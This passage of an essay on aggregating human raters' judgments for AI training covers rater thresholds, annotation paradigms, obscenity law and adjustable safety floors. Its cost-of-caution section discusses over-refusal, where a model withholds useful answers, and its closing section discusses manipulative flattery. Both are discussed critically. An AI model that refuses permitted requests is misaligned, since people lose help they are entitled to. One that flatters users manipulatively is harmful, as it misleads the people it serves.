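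| Noticing | One rater objects to something that the others overlooked | The others would object too if someone showed it to them | The label should follow the rater who noticed |
| Exposure | The flaw harms some people much more than others | People have a stronger claim to limit a harm that falls on them | Their thresholds should count for more |
| Equality | All the raters understand the response | None of them has special authority over how much the flaw matters | Each rater's threshold should count the same |
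| Cost of caution | A strict threshold removes responses for every user | Some users would have benefited and would not have minded the flaw | The developer should weigh their loss against the harm prevented |

### Noticing

Like the nurse, the other raters don't want wrong doses, so a developer who follows the nurse is applying the majority's own standard with better information. The argument from noticing therefore doesn't require giving the nurse a higher status than other raters.

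But better information can also make people more tolerant, so the strictest rater is sometimes the one who lacks relevant knowledge or experience. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) cites research in which people were less likely to call text in African American English offensive if they knew that it was in that dialect or that its author was probably Black. It also cites a finding that less experienced raters label more items as hate speech than experienced ones do.

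A defender of the argument can accept this, because its premises support using the best-informed judgment, whether strict or tolerant. Those premises don't help when all the raters have seen the relevant facts and some still don't mind.

### Exposure

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for consulting the group that a possibly offensive statement targets. Its members would be the most affected, and they probably have the most relevant experience. The second reason is a version of the argument from noticing, since outsiders with the same knowledge might agree with the group. If outsiders understand the harm and still don't mind it, only the first reason applies.

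However, members of a group disagree with one another, so giving the group more weight doesn't determine which member's threshold to use. A developer can average their ratings, as MaxMin-RLHF in effect does, but the other members may then outvote a discerning one.

The people most affected may also want less caution than bystanders do. Someone describing abuse they have suffered may need a frank answer that another rater would flag on their behalf. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. The raters consistently expected others to find the images more harmful. If they had accurately predicted the reactions of people like themselves, the two averages would have matched, so they were either overestimating other people's reactions or thinking of people more vulnerable than themselves.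 A developer can find out which by asking the vulnerable people directly.

### Predicting the targeted group's ratings

The few people who rate a text may include no one from a small group. Fleisig and colleagues tried to address this with two models. One predicts which groups a comment targets. The other predicts how offensive a particular rater would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4, using the text, the rater's demographic details and their answers to a survey about online experiences. Together the models estimate what members of the targeted group would think, so that a developer can find comments on which the group probably disagrees with the majority.

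The table gives the average error in points for raters who belonged to the targeted group. The standard model had no information about the raters.

| Prediction | Standard model | With information about raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One member's rating | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| The members' average rating | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Ratings where members found the comment at least somewhat offensive | 0.96 | 0.80 |

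The extra information helped, but the errors were larger where the group objected, which is where a developer most needs the prediction. Fleisig and colleagues call the predictions in those cases accurate, but an error of 0.80 could mean predicting almost no objection where members scored theirs as 1. The system can also select the wrong groups to consult. In a check of 100 comments, the first model identified exactly the right groups 58% of the time and was at least partly right 81% of the time.

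Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group as if all its members agreed, and against using predicted ratings instead of recruiting more raters from the group. They suggest using the model to find comments that more members of the group should judge. A developer may not need much private information for this, because race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem predicted individual ratings about as well as a full set of demographic details.

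### Equality

Treating raters equally isn't enough to determine an aggregation rule, since both majority voting and the any-flag rule do this. The case for majority voting also requires treating objections and approvals alike, as in May's theorem.

Giving each rater one vote can still treat users unequally if the panel doesn't resemble them. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on aging can differ from those of crowdworkers, who are mostly younger. A majority vote among crowdworkers hides the older adults' views.

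The developer can recruit more older raters or give the existing ones more weight. Suppose older adults make up 25% of users but only 5 of 100 raters. Giving each of the five a weight of 5, and everyone else 0.79, raises older adults' share of the total weight to 25%. But these weights also reduce the effective panel size from 100 to 54 and give the five raters' quirks more influence. Even on a balanced panel, the other 75% would outvote older adults whenever the two groups disagreed.

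### The cost of caution

A strict threshold applies to every user of the model, including those who would have welcomed the response. The clearest example is over-refusal, where users lose useful answers. A stricter threshold that removes 200 useful answers for each harmful one is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is more than 200 times as bad as the loss of a useful one.

Adding up benefits and harms across people could let many small benefits outweigh a severe injury to one person, who gets nothing in return. A developer can respond by refusing such trade-offs above some level of harm and weighing the downsides of caution only for milder flaws. But caution can do severe harm too. For example, someone who asks which painkillers are dangerous together and gets a refusal may guess and take a dangerous combination.

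### Facts, harm and taste

When a flaw is factual, the raters who notice it have the strongest claim to set the threshold. A wrong dose is wrong however many raters accept it, and they can confirm the error in a reference book. Giving every rater an equal say is a poor way to decide whether the dose is wrong, though it has some bearing on how heavily to penalize a trivial error.

Judging harm usually means weighing the risk of exposure against the downsides of caution. The people at risk and the people who need the answer both have a stake, and counting raters' votes doesn't measure either one. People may also not notice a harm until someone explains it.

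On matters of taste, raters should start with equal weight, since a reader who dislikes exclamation marks has no more authority than one who enjoys them. Another reason not to let the strictest reader decide is that every veto makes the writing less varied. There is still some reason to give more weight to readers who notice more. Lay readers tolerated the clichés that experts disliked, but they also preferred the writing of fine-tuned models, which had fewer clichés.

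A manipulative sentence can involve all three kinds of judgment. Whether it misleads is partly a factual matter. The user bears the harm, and people differ in how much warmth they like. A developer who asks raters only whether the response is "bad" can't tell which kind of judgment the raters are making.

### The most susceptible reader

Courts faced a similar choice when they had to decide whose reaction makes a book obscene. In the English case *R. v. Hicklin* (1868), the authorities wanted to destroy copies of an anti-Catholic pamphlet about the confessional. Chief Justice Alexander Cockburn asked whether the material tended to "deprave and corrupt" people who might come across it and "whose minds are open to such immoral influences." The seller's good intentions were no defense. British and American courts used this test for nearly a century, according to *Obscene intentions and corrupting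 effects* (Oxford University Press, 2017).

The Hicklin test let the most susceptible likely reader set the threshold for obscenity. It also let courts condemn a whole book for an isolated passage, much as the any-flag rule lets one rater condemn a response for one phrase they dislike.

Two American decisions in 1957 departed from that standard. In *Butler v. Michigan*, the defendant had sold a police officer a book that the trial judge thought could corrupt young people. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the law limited adults to "reading only what is fit for children". Michigan had a separate law against giving such books to minors, so it could protect them without restricting adults.

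Four months later, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the Hicklin test in *Roth v. United States* (1957) because it could suppress legitimate writing about sex. The Court approved judging a work as a whole by its effect on the average person, under the community's current standards. The trial judge had told the jury not to rely on the reactions of the "highly prudish" or of sophisticated people who would be unmoved. The Court upheld the convictions, so a standard based on the average person can still lead to punishment.

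In a later case, *Pinkus v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a jury to count sensitive adults as part of the community, as long as it didn't focus on them. Averaging similarly includes the strictest rater, while the any-flag rule lets that rater decide. The Court excluded children because a jury that counted them might reach a much lower "average". A rating panel's threshold also depends on who is included. Adding two raters with thresholds of 1 to the panel of five would lower the median threshold from 6 to 5, even though no original member had changed their mind.

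### Where the legal comparison fails

The Hicklin test protected readers whom the court thought easily corrupted, but the court didn't assume that they understood the book better than other people did. A nurse who objects to a wrong dose in a response understands that response better than other raters do. The Court's reasons for rejecting the most susceptible reader as the standard therefore count against deferring to the strictest rater, but not against deferring to the most discerning one.

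The penalties also differ. An obscenity conviction can send a person to prison, and the Constitution limits what a government may punish. A company that lowers a response's reward restricts only what its own product writes, which takes less evidence to justify. The company can also subtract a little reward for a mild flaw, whereas a court must find the defendant guilty or not guilty.

Other differences make strictness more harmful in training. Banning a book removes one title among many, but a reward affects every similar response the model will write, and training magnifies small differences in reward. However, a language model, unlike a printed book, can respond differently to a child and an adult if it has reliable information about who is asking.

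### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

A developer can also take the choice of threshold away from raters. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In *descriptive annotation*, raters give their own opinions, as in a survey. In *prescriptive annotation*, they apply a standard that someone else has written.

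The choice affects how the developer should interpret disagreement between raters. Under the descriptive approach, a disagreement may be a difference of belief that the developer wants to record, and a majority vote would discard it. Under the prescriptive approach, either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and the developer should fix the problem. Röttger and colleagues object to datasets whose creators never chose an approach, because the labels neither represent people's beliefs nor follow one standard consistently. They don't consider either approach better in general.

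The experiment comparing the approaches had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Each group received different instructions. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement between raters, like Cohen's kappa, but works for more than two raters.

| Instructions | Average agreement between two raters | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
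| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Raters agreed with each other no more when given the short definition than when asked for their personal opinions. So a developer who tells raters to flag anything "harmful" and adds a sentence of explanation is probably still collecting their personal thresholds.

Trained raters with detailed guidelines reached similar agreement on language models' responses. In Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues' *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS* (2023), three raters labeled 3,000 responses to 100 dangerous prompts, such as requests for help with suicide or fraud. All three agreed on 92% of the responses. If each had labeled a random 20% unsafe, about the actual rate, they would all have agreed on only 52%.

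That 92% is probably close to the best a developer can expect. Vidgen and colleagues chose prompts that models should almost always refuse, and they revised the guidelines over several rounds to resolve disputes about edge cases. Even so, the raters split on 250 responses, and a majority vote decided those.

### What a written standard leaves open

Guidelines can make raters equally strict without making them equally able to spot errors. Raters may all follow the rule "flag any dose above the recommended maximum", but those who don't know the maximum will still miss doses that exceed it. The developer therefore needs to either give raters a drug reference or have a nurse apply the rule.

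Under a written standard, whoever writes the guidelines sets the threshold, so the question of who has a claim to set it remains. Röttger and colleagues warn that the guidelines can disregard minority beliefs if marginalized people don't help write them. They see an advantage in making the chosen standard visible, because people can then challenge it. But this works only if the developer publishes the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues mention that outsiders saw 300 pages of Facebook's rules for moderators in 2021 because a whistleblower shared them.

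No set of guidelines covers every case, so raters use their own judgment for the rest. The three psychiatrists had practiced together using the same scales and still applied different standards for boundaries. Wang and colleagues found that people judging images often gave reasons outside the official categories, such as fear at a distorted face. They recommend more flexible guidelines and separate questions about harm to oneself and harm to others.

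### Inferring the rules that raters follow

A developer can look for these gaps in the ratings themselves. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* describes a method with three steps:

1. A language model marks which concepts appear in each conversation, such as "model: asks a follow-up question".
2. A simple model learns which combinations of concepts lead a particular rater to answer "unsafe".
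3. The researchers compare that rater's rules with rules learned from experts' labels.

On DICES, the method found two questions that the written policy had left open. Some raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing a harmful request or correcting the user. Others objected when it asked friendly follow-up questions about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled both kinds of reply safe. The paper acknowledges that the objectors had a point, since a follow-up question can encourage the user to continue. Once the developer knows what the raters disagree about, one addition to the guidelines can settle the dispute for thousands of ratings.

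The rules also differed between groups of raters. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. The method identifies the rule behind the disagreement, but it doesn't show whether the groups had different values or expected different consequences.

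The inferred rules are approximate. The paper's abstract gives an accuracy above 80% for predicting language models' safety labels, but its tables show 71 to 83%, depending on the model, the dataset and the version of the method. In another test, the researchers edited texts to remove the features that supposedly explained an "unsafe" label, and the original judge usually changed its verdict as predicted.

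The paper suggests adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those learned from majority votes. This is in effect an alternative way of aggregating ratings, although the paper says it isn't. The added rules can only make more responses count as unsafe, so the result is an any-flag rule for groups, with the same risk of excessive caution.

Asking raters for their reasons is a more direct way to find gaps in the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes that they report it with each label. If they could also answer "none of these, but I still object", the developer would have a list of possible flaws that the guidelines omit.

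Clearer wording alone can't resolve some disagreements between raters. The annotator-policy study gives the example of an instruction that a model should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Anyone who makes the instruction more precise must decide whose understanding of freedom and equality to use, and raters with different values will disagree about that decision too.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

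A developer can set its own standard, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, its models should serve what people value. They should usually treat people's instructions as the best evidence of those values. For a mild flaw within the boundaries, this gives the user's threshold more authority than a rater's. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed guidance on style, and argues that more capable models need judgment for situations that instructions don't cover.

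Broad values can adapt to new cases better than a long list of rules, but they leave more room for disagreement. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, raters given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than raters who gave their personal opinions. Language models may apply a broad principle more consistently than those raters did. But someone still has to judge whether a response showed enough "care", and two careful judges could reasonably disagree.

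### A common floor with adjustable thresholds

One possible compromise is for the developer to set a floor, a minimum standard that no user can switch off, and let users choose how strict the model should be above it. Michigan could have made a similar arrangement, with one law for minors and more freedom for adults.

Suppose users' thresholds are spread evenly over the panel's five values, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8. If everyone gets the same threshold, the best choice is the median, 6, which differs from users' own thresholds by an average of 1.6 points. Now suppose the floor excludes any response rated above 7 for seriousness, and users can choose any threshold up to that limit. Only the most tolerant fifth of users can't have the threshold they want, and the average difference falls to 0.2 points.

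The benefit depends on people using the setting. If 80% of users, spread evenly over the five thresholds, leave it at a default of 6, the average difference is still 1.3 points. The developer therefore has to choose the default almost as carefully as a single threshold for everyone. Personalized reward models could estimate each user's preference instead, but users can't easily inspect or correct those estimates.

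People also want different thresholds at different times. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out that an assistant for writing fantasy games should be able to discuss violence that would be out of place in an assistant for a kindergarten. The same person might use both. Leibo and colleagues doubt that a society needs everyone to share the same goals, and they worry that pursuing alignment may lead one group to impose its values on others. Separate settings for each application would leave a developer with fewer disagreements to resolve for everybody.

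Adjustable thresholds work best for matters of taste, since a user who allows more exclamation marks affects hardly anyone else. They are also reasonable for some risks that users understand and take only on themselves. They don't suit harm to other people, because a user can't consent on behalf of the group an insult targets or the victim of a fraud. Those harms should be covered by a floor that users can't lower, and the people exposed to them have a strong claim to help set it.

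The floor should also cover flaws that users can't see. Nobody can meaningfully choose to tolerate wrong doses that they won't recognize. Manipulative flattery raises the same problem, because it works best on people who don't notice it. A user can reasonably ask for a warmer tone, but that isn't consent to manipulation, so the developer still needs raters who can tell when warmth becomes manipulation.
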